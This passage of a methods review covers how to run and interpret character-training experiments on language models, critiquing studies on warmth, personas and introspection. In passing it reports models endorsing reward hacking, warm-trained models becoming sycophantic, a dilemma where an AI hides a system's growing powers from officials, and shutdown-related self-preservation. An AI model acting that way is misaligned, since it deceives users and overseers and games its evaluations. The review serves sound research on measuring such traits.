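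| Source of the direction | Self-report changed | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or of Big Five profiles | 31 of 40 cases | 0 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices in the games | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 cases |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 cases | 11 of 16 cases |

The instructions seem to affect both self-reported and actual risk-taking, but only 32% of their effect on choices remained after the researchers removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger numbers. By combining two directions, the researchers could also raise one while lowering the other, which worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

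These results came from steering rather than training, and each game involved single decisions. The directions based on the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they don't seem to represent a general taste for risk either. Character training might tie self-report to behavior more closely, but we can't tell whether it does by measuring only self-report.

Prompts produce a similar gap. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that persona prompts clearly changed models' self-reports but did not consistently change their behavior. Training can produce one too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as compatible with good behavior. The model then endorsed this view, even in debates and under hostile prompts. But after learning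 to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents. If it had fully absorbed the view, learning to hack should have had little effect on its other behavior, as with inoculation prompting.

A model's self-descriptions may also have little to do with that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Across nine evaluations, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the models' measured behavior. When the models were asked about capable AI agents in general, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with their own behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised these correlations to 0.24 and 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. So these self-descriptions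 mostly reflect what models know about AI assistants.

Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behavior improved some of their self-predictions. But it also changed their behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before fine-tuning.

Even when a questionnaire is designed for AI assistants, their answers can be a poor guide to their behavior. Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about traits such as caution and wordiness for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The models' answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the same models' replies was 0.09.

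### Choices, free text and agentic tasks

A forced-choice test offers a few fixed options, such as reporting the deletion or moving on to the next task. It takes few resources to run and needs no judge. But for the candid assistant, listing "report the deletion" as an option suggests a behavior that is supposed to be unprompted. The format can also change the size of an effect, though studies reviewed in *GYROval* (2026) differ on whether it makes the effect larger or smaller.

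Free-text responses avoid suggesting the answer, but someone has to classify each one. In an agentic task, the researcher can check the log to see what happened, such as whether the assistant mentioned in a message that the script had deleted the records. However, agentic tests are slow and expensive, and the behavior is often so rare in them that arms are hard to compare.

Dhoot and colleagues measured the same attitude to risk using menus of gambles and four other formats: decisions embedded in a longer document, odds expressed in words, budgets to divide freely, and tool calls. On these four variations, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. Models trained on worked answers to the menus did so 46% to 57% of the time. Without a menu, they often reused the template they had learned and put the whole budget on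 the gamble. In the two Gemma models, however, training on the menus worked as well as character training or better.

For the candid assistant, I'd make the agentic task the main outcome and use forced choice for quick checks along the way.

### When a judge model scores tone

After its script deletes the records, the assistant might write, "I want to be completely open with you: the cleanup had some unexpected effects, and I take full responsibility." Or it might write, "Finished. The script deleted rows 40 to 90 and I can't restore them." A judge model rating candor might score the first message higher, although only the second reports the loss. Since character training readily changes tone, this mistake would inflate the difference between the trained and neutral arms.

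The judge should answer a factual question, such as whether the message states that records are gone and that the assistant's script deleted them. The researcher can test the judge by rewriting the neutral arm's messages in the trained character's tone without changing any facts. If the judge then counts more of these messages as reports, tone is affecting its answers.

Contreras compared three judge models with 151 human raters. The judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. On a trait close to general helpfulness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with the humans'. That difference comes from a single test (p = 0.04), but it is a reason not to treat agreement between a self-report and a judge as strong confirmation.

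The grading instructions also affect the size of the measured effect. Mukherjee and colleagues graded 547,156 answers under two sets of instructions and classed 25.4% as unsafe under the first and 4.3% under the second. In 11 comparisons between training on bad and on good medical advice, the differences on home-repair questions were 34 to 96 points under the first set and between about zero and 10 under the second. A result in percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the grading instructions. Every arm needs the same judge and instructions, and the judge shouldn't know which arm a reply came from.

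### Comparing arms at equal doses

An arm can seem to generalize better just because it learned the trained behavior more thoroughly (see the section on held-out behaviors). We call the rate of the trained behavior the dose.

The researcher can use the probit-linear relation that Mukherjee and colleagues found to work out how much of a gap between two arms the dose explains. In an invented example, the self-attributed arm admits budget errors 90% of the time and reports deleted records 34% of the time, while the arm trained on material about Corin does so 80% and 27% of the time. To find the slope of the line, the researcher trains the Corin arm at several learning rates and plots its admission and reporting rates against each other on the probit scale.

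If the slope is 0.6, the line through the Corin arm's result gives, at a dose of 90%,

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.27) + 0.6\,[\Phi^{-1}(0.90) - \Phi^{-1}(0.80)] \approx -0.61 + 0.6 \times 0.44 \approx -0.35,$$

which corresponds to a rate of 36%. The Corin arm would therefore be expected to report the loss 36% of the time if it had learned its material as well as the self-attributed arm did. The self-attributed arm's 34% is slightly below the line, so the 7-point gap is no evidence that attribution matters. If both arms had a dose of 85%, the two results would lie one above the other on the plot, and dose couldn't explain the gap.

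Matching the doses is better than correcting for them afterwards. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line to predict unsafe advice in a model they had left out, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the gap in this example. They also compared runs directly, pairing those whose rates on the trained topic differed by at most two points, and chose the pairs before looking at results on other topics. A researcher can do the same by saving checkpoints during training and, before running the held-out test, picking the one from each run that is closest to an 85% dose.

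The researcher has to measure each arm's dose in the frame that the arm trained on. For the Corin arm, that means asking the model to complete Corin's conversations. Matching the arms on how often the default assistant admits budget errors would remove part of the attribution effect, because that rate may depend on whom the material was about. In an arm trained only on identity statements, the trained behavior is self-description, so self-report is the right measure of its dose. The neutral arm has no dose to match.

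### A worked example

Suppose now that the doses are equal and that the three arms report deleted records at these rates. The numbers are invented.

| Arm | Reports deleted records |
|---|---|
| Self-attributed | 34% |
| Attributed to Corin | 27% |
| Neutral | 9% |

The total effect of training is 34 − 9 = 25 points. Of these, 34 − 27 = 7 points depend on the material being about the assistant. The other 18 appear even when the material is about Corin.

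How certain the 7 points are depends on how much the result varies when the researcher repeats the training. Let *s* be the standard deviation between runs of the same arm, and let *n* be the number of runs per arm. The 95% interval for the difference between two arms is

$$\hat\Delta \pm t_{0.975,\,2n-2}\; s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where *t* comes from Student's distribution and is larger when there are few runs. With *s* = 5 points, the results are as follows.

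| Runs per arm | Margin | Interval for the 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±21.5 | −14.5 to 28.5 |
| 3 | ±11.3 | −4.3 to 18.3 |
| 5 | ±7.3 | −0.3 to 14.3 |
| 10 | ±4.7 | 2.3 to 11.7 |

Five runs per arm are more than enough to show that training had an effect, since the interval for the 25-point effect is about 18 to 32 points. They aren't quite enough to show that attribution had an effect, because the interval for attribution includes zero. It would also be wrong to conclude that attribution makes no difference, since the same interval includes 14 points, more than half of the total effect.

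Showing that attribution makes no difference requires an equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain how to run one on training runs in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. The researcher decides in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then checks whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that range. If we treat anything under 5 points as negligible, five runs per arm can't establish equivalence even if the measured difference is zero, because the interval extends 5.9 points on either side of it. With ten runs per arm the interval extends 3.9 points, so the measured difference would have to be less than about 1.1 points. The test matters for the resemblance view of the self-model, which predicts almost no attribution effect once format and resemblance match.

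### Why training runs are the unit of replication

If a researcher trained each arm once, sampled 1,000 answers from each model and found rates of 34% and 27%, the usual margin of error on the 7-point difference would be about ±4.0 points. With 10,000 answers from each, it would be about ±1.3. But this calculation only shows that these two particular models differ, and two models trained on the same data with different random seeds would differ too. If the standard deviation between runs were 5 points, a gap of 7 points or more would appear about a third of the time even if the arms were identical.

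Knopov and Shvai separate the two sources of error. If σ² is the variance between runs and *v* is the variance from the choice of test items, the average over *n* runs, each with its own test items, has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + v}{n}.$$

More test items reduce *v* but leave σ² as it was. Only more runs reduce both.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. For weeks they blamed disappointing accuracy on their data and built new datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. By their formula, a 90% chance of detecting a true effect of 7 points requires about 11 runs per arm if the standard deviation is 5 points.

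Repeating a training run can even reverse the direction of an effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, one Llama model's misalignment score rose by 0.33 in one run and fell by 0.37 in the other. The fall was statistically significant by the paper's test (p = 0.038), so anyone with only that run could have reported that training on insecure code makes the model better behaved.

Jose and Stastny handled this well in an appendix, where they treated each run as one observation, although the error bars in their main chart come from pooled test answers. The four runs that followed training on the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, and the five runs without the documents scored from 0.25 to 0.36. They then calculated how often shuffling the runs between the groups would produce such a large gap, which gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with that many runs. With three runs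 in each group, the lowest possible value in a two-sided test is 0.10, so an experiment of that size can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

All four runs with documents apparently started from the same document-trained model, so the spread in their results doesn't include variation from the document stage. When character training has two stages, the researcher should repeat both stages. Several checkpoints from one run don't count as separate runs either, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the same run.

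If some arms are too expensive to repeat often, the researcher can pool all the arms to estimate the spread between runs. Nadaf applied the spread from training conditions with several seeds to those with only one. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) combined five runs of one configuration with two runs of each of 15 others. Pooling assumes that the spread is similar in every arm, which is doubtful for an arm whose rate is close to 0% or 100%.

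### Rates near 0% and 100%

The interaction between demonstrations and identity statements involves four arms, so its variance is twice that of a simple difference between two arms, and the researcher needs about twice as many runs for the same precision.

The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose the model reports the loss 30% of the time in the neutral arm, 60% in the statements-only arm and 90% in the demonstrations-only arm. If the two effects added up, the rate in the combined arm would be 120%, which is impossible. Even if it reaches 98%, the interaction is (98 − 90) − (60 − 30) = −22 percentage points. With the same four rates on the probit scale, there is almost no interaction.

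When the behavior's rate is near zero, two independent effects can instead look like a positive interaction in percentage points, as in the earlier example of two training stages that each multiply the odds of a behavior. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results, report the results on the other scale as well, and be cautious if the two scales lead to different conclusions.

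A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite value on the probit scale, so Mukherjee and colleagues replace *k* successes out of *n* with (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). That works for drawing a line through many points, but zero successes in 100 trials then becomes −2.58 and zero in 1,000 becomes −3.29. An interaction that includes an arm at 0% or 100% therefore depends partly on how many answers the researcher sampled.

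A floor can also hide a simple difference between arms. In Mukherjee and colleagues' matched pairs, training only the last layers instead of the first lowered unsafe advice on new topics by a median of 2 points, but by a median of 28 points among pairs with a dose of at least 50%. Comparing arms only at a low dose would have made the choice of layers seem almost irrelevant.

It is best to adjust the test before the experiment. If the neutral-arm model never reports the deleted records in a few trial runs, the researcher can make the loss more noticeable. If it always reports them, adding a deadline or an impatient manager might make reporting less automatic. These trial runs shouldn't count towards the final result.

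### Fixing predictions in advance

A researcher can choose whichever outcome, judge, checkpoint or scale makes the result look best. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the 5% significance threshold. Trying several judges, checkpoints or scales raises that chance further.

Before the final training runs, the researcher should therefore write down the outcome, the expected result, the contrast between arms, the grading instructions, the dose, the rule for choosing checkpoints and the number of runs. The number of runs should be fixed in advance because adding runs until the interval excludes zero makes a false positive more likely. A few trial runs can help to set that number, but they often underestimate the variance. Knopov and Shvai recommend planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the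 estimate.

*Strangers to Themselves* is a good example to follow. The researchers chose their settings on one part of the data and fixed their main claims and margins before scoring the rest. The paper reports that three outcomes did not replicate as predicted. It also compares the flattering bias in questions about the self with the bias in questions about a generic agent. It labels this comparison descriptive because the researchers added it after seeing the test data.

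Setting a threshold in advance also guards against overstating a real but small effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their model further to make it follow an instruction to reason in English. Compliance rose by 9.1 points, but they had committed to a higher threshold and reported that the result fell short of it.

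## What published character-training studies controlled for and what they left out

The controls a study needs depend on the claim it is meant to support. A neutral arm and several runs are enough to show that training changed a behavior, but not that a trait spread to held-out behaviors or that the self-model changed.

A reader can judge a study by asking six questions:

1. Did the researchers train a neutral arm on the same amount and format of text?
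2. Did two arms share the same sentences or behaviors, with only the framing changed?
3. Did one arm attribute the material to another character?
4. Did anyone search the training data for the measured behavior, including paraphrases of it?
5. Does the outcome record what the model does, and not just what it reports about itself?
6. Did the researchers repeat the training and base their uncertainty on the runs?

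*When Personas Become Self-Relevant* (August 2026), a small project by a solo researcher, shows how much a control can matter. The researcher trained Llama-3.1-8B to be detached from its persona, then measured how far threats such as shutdown moved the model's activations along a direction for attachment to the persona. The training reduced this movement across 43 prompts (p = 0.001), but the reduction was even larger in a comparison model trained only to show less self-preservation. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like good evidence that detachment matters.

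Self-reports also need controls. In *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuning improved models' predictions about their own discriminatory decisions, but it also made each model more typical, so the average behavior of other models predicted its decisions better too. Only improvement in self-prediction beyond that gain could reflect self-knowledge.

For the fourth question, reporting a leakage rate is more useful than saying that the data are clean. Wu and colleagues searched their training replies for the kinds of content that the untrained parts of their questionnaire covered, and found some in 0.3% to 3.6% of the replies.

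The table applies the checklist to the main training studies discussed so far and to two papers from 2026. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* is the final published version of the warmth experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how training one trait changes others. A dash means there is no clear evidence of a control, but one may exist, since researchers often describe extra experimental arms in appendices and supplements.

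| Study | Neutral arm | Matched content | Other character | Data search | Behavioral outcome | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | In 3 of 10 models | In 3 of 10 models | In 3 of 10 models | Yes | Yes | 1 or 3 |
| Hao and Ho | — | — | — | Partly | Hypothetical choices | 1 |
| *Story Imprinting* | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | — |
| Hahm and colleagues | Partly | — | — | Partly | Partly | — |
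| Kutasov and colleagues | — | Partly | — | — | Yes | — |
| De la Fuente and Conmy | Yes | Yes | — | — | Yes | — |
| Dhoot and colleagues | Partly | Partly | — | Partly | Yes | 1 |
| Khursheed and colleagues | — | Partly | — | — | Yes | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | — | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | — |
| Betley and colleagues | Yes | Yes | — | — | Yes | — |
| Tan and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Partly | — | Yes | — |
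| Jose and Stastny | — | — | — | — | Yes | 4 or 5 |
| *Open Character Training* | — | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Partly | — | — | Partly | Yes | — |
| *Side Effects of Character Training* | — | — | — | — | Partly | — |

Few studies have an other-character arm. Zhao and colleagues changed the role the model was playing, and Tan and colleagues changed its name. Only Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences both as the model's own thoughts and as another person's. Most of the other studies set out to show that an effect exists or to make training work better, so the omission is not a flaw in them.

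### The introspective stage of Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built the *Open Character Training* pipeline and used it to train 11 personas, including a poetic one and a malicious one, into each of three small open models.

The method starts with a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the smaller model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimization then trains the smaller model to favor GLM's replies over its own. This stage, called distillation, uses about 6 million tokens.

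In the next stage, introspection, the distilled model writes mostly about itself. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, including requests for a Wikipedia-style biography, a diary entry and a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also has 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The constitution is in the prompt while the model writes. The researchers then remove it and run supervised fine-tuning on the 12,000 transcripts, which total about 8 million tokens.

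To test how well a persona holds up, Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a user out of character. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. A classifier predicted the persona from this second reply. After distillation alone, its F1 score was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both training stages, the scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

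The second stage clearly helped, but possibly for reasons other than introspection. The distilled models had trained on about 6 million tokens and the full models on about 14 million, so any additional in-character text might have had the same effect. Distillation also used only single exchanges, while the ten-turn conversations gave the full models practice at the later turns that the test measures.

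The missing arm would start from the same distilled checkpoint. With the constitution in its prompt, the model would write 10,000 in-character replies to ordinary requests, such as planning a trip, and 2,000 ten-turn chats about similar subjects. The researcher would remove passages where the assistant describes itself, match the total to 8 million tokens and train with the same settings. If the score for Llama still rose to 0.95, introspective content would be unnecessary for this result. If it stayed near 0.79, the researcher could add an arm trained on the same biographies and diaries with Corin's name in them, to test whether those texts have to be about the model.

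Maiya and colleagues only speculate that models learn details of character beyond the constitution from introspective data. They suggest investigating the mechanism by "varying the amount, diversity, or even source of these introspective data."

There is some evidence against the objection that introspection helps only because it adds more training. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested checkpoints of a Qwen model as it learned the loving persona. Some checkpoints from partway through distillation scored higher than the final distillation checkpoint, so further distillation had apparently stopped helping. The highest score came at the end of introspection. However, this was one persona in one model, and introspection also changed the training method and the format of the text.

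Maiya and colleagues describe the gains from introspection as a sign of a deeper change in the persona. They consider a trait deep if it changes how the assistant behaves when it isn't playing a role. They told models to stop role-playing and respond naturally, and the trained models usually stayed in character more than models that had only a persona prompt. This is good evidence that the effects of training last better than those of prompting. But a model that had learned only a style would also keep it, because it has no role-play instruction to abandon.

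Training three models on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The rankings ordered about 150 traits by how much each model preferred to express them. The shared constitution could explain this convergence, but all three models had also learned from GLM's replies, and GLM judged which traits they expressed. A neutral arm is particularly important here. Training each model on GLM's replies without a constitution would show how much of the convergence comes from having the same teacher.

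### Warm models and their cold counterparts

Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the warm versions of 3,667 replies. Training on these versions raised the error rate on factual questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points across the five models. When the user stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points. To conclude that warmth caused the errors, they needed to rule out fine-tuning in general, shorter replies and mistakes that the rewriting introduced as causes.

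The evidence on the first two is good. The published paper includes cold-trained versions of three models, one more than the preprint. Their replies were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Controlling for reply length reduced the average effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Cold training pushes a model toward the opposite style, not a neutral one, and being direct and concise may itself improve accuracy. The gap between warm and cold models could therefore overstate the harm from warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles "may differ along dimensions beyond warmth alone." For GPT-4o, the learning-rate multiplier also differed, at 0.25 for the warm model and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was less stable. A useful neutral control would be a model trained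 on the same replies, each paraphrased by GPT-4o without changing its tone.

The rewriting is harder to rule out. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and facts, and compared 50 random rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were accurate, the 95% upper limit on the share *p* of altered replies would come from

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.058,$$

which is over 200 of the 3,667 replies. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction to sound kinder, the models could have learned the errors directly from demonstrations. A judge model could compare every rewrite with its original at little cost.

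The main analysis used 439,792 answers but only ten models, five original and five warm, so its tiny p-values give little information about variation between training runs. Errors increased in all five models after warm training, which is more convincing. If warm training were equally likely to raise or lower errors in each model, the chance of five increases would be 1 in 32. But all five were trained on the same rewrites, so a flaw in the rewrites could have affected them all.

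Ibrahim and colleagues' claims became more cautious between the 2025 preprint and the published paper. The preprint's title says that warm training "makes" models less reliable, while the published title says that it "can" reduce accuracy. In the published paper, they write that warmth-related changes "probably drive" the errors and that the cold arm rules out properties of the data as the cause. The second claim is too strong because the warm and cold styles also differ in other ways.

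In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmer training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is a different measure. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% has lost 30 points, or 37.5% of its accuracy. The average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, much smaller than the figure in the press release.

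Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty may conflict in human conversations, or that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. They don't claim to have found a changed self-model. They set out to show an effect and made a strong case for it, and they didn't need an arm with Corin's warm replies to do that.

### How training one trait changes the others

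For *Side Effects of Character Training*, researchers tested 11 versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, each trained on one of the constitutions from *Open Character Training*, and scored every version under all 11. They used EigenBench, a method in which language models judge one another. Two models answer a moral dilemma, and a third chooses the answer that better fits a given constitution, without knowing which models wrote them. The method then calculates each model's share of the judges' trust, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves. If the trained model's share is *t* and the untrained model's is *t*₀, the change in score is

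$$\Delta = 400\log_{10}\frac{t}{t_0}.$$

Training a model on a constitution raised its score under that constitution by an average of 156 points, which corresponds to about 2.5 times the untrained model's share of trust. The gains ranged from 15 points for goodness to 241 for sycophancy.

Training had side effects. Every constitution except goodness lowered the goodness score, including the loving one. The sarcastic model gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned.

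Without a neutral arm, the study can't show that the characters caused the loss of goodness. The researchers suggest that Qwen was already close to its best on this trait, so any further fine-tuning risked making it worse. If they are right, neutral training would lower goodness too. Comparing the ten losses would be more informative, because if one character lowers goodness much more than the rest, its content is probably the cause.

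The link between sarcasm and misalignment may depend on how the judges score ironic replies. In one dilemma, another AI offers to help a traffic-control system hide its growing powers from city officials. The sarcastic model's answer begins "Oh yes!" and calls the plan "delightfully Orwellian". Most people would take this as mockery, but a judge that took it literally would count it as support for deception. A better test would record whether each reply recommends hiding the information.

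Other results don't settle whether the link is real or comes from how the models were judged. Models that another group had trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice also scored higher on sarcasm. This is some evidence of a real link, but the scores came from the same judging method. The link disappeared when the researchers used a prompt to make the model sarcastic. They explain that the judges saw the prompted sarcasm as a performance, but that explanation again makes the result depend on how judges interpret tone.

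It is also unclear which training stage produced the side effects. According to the main text, the researchers used adapters released by Maiya and colleagues, which combine distillation and introspection, but according to the appendix, the main comparison used checkpoints from the end of distillation. The error bars account only for resampling the judgments, not for repeating the training.

The researchers also combined three trained characters with three persona prompts. They calculated the share of variation in the scores that came from training as

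$$\frac{SS_{\text{train}}}{SS_{\text{train}} + SS_{\text{prompt}}},$$

where each *SS* measures how far the average scores differ between trained characters or between prompts. Training accounted for 95.2% of the variation in loving scores and 42.6% of the variation in misalignment scores. The researchers conclude that the loving model resists prompts while the misaligned model is easier to change.

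These percentages can't establish that, because each one pools all three trained models. The formula also drops the residual, which would contain any differences in how the models respond to prompts. The researchers also cite the individual scores, which are the right evidence because they show how much each trained model changes from one prompt to another.

The study supports its practical recommendation to measure more than the intended trait. Its judges also rated the sarcastic model as more misaligned. The study's claim that this is a harmful generalization goes further, and would require evidence about what the model actually recommends.

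### Anthropic's first account of Claude's character

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) described character training before any of these experiments. Some of the traits it lists for Claude 3 concern conduct, such as telling people the truth instead of what they want to hear. Others are statements about what Claude is, such as that it is an AI without a body and can't remember past conversations.

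Anthropic had Claude rank its own answers, as Askell described, and trained a preference model on the rankings. It used this process for both identity statements and descriptions of conduct, so Claude 3's behavior can't show whether the identity statements had any effect beyond that of the descriptions.

Anthropic wrote that this method can teach Claude to "internalize its character traits". If that means Claude's self-model changes, supporting the claim would require an other-character arm, and Anthropic's account reports no comparisons. It may only mean that Claude shows the traits without having them in its prompt. Anthropic also wrote that a model's traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations. Supporting that claim would require tests of held-out behavior.

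Anthropic claimed only that Claude 3 being more engaging "might be partially attributable" to character training. Testing this would have required comparing Claude 3 with a version that had no character training. Anthropic's researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behavior, so they may have made comparisons they did not publish. The company wrote the account to explain a method to readers, so it would be unfair to judge it as an experiment.

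Anthropic has since published a much longer description of Claude's character, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for the model's values and behavior. Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, according to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. Outsiders therefore can't isolate the effect of any one stage by comparing two released versions of Claude, but they can run controlled experiments on open models.
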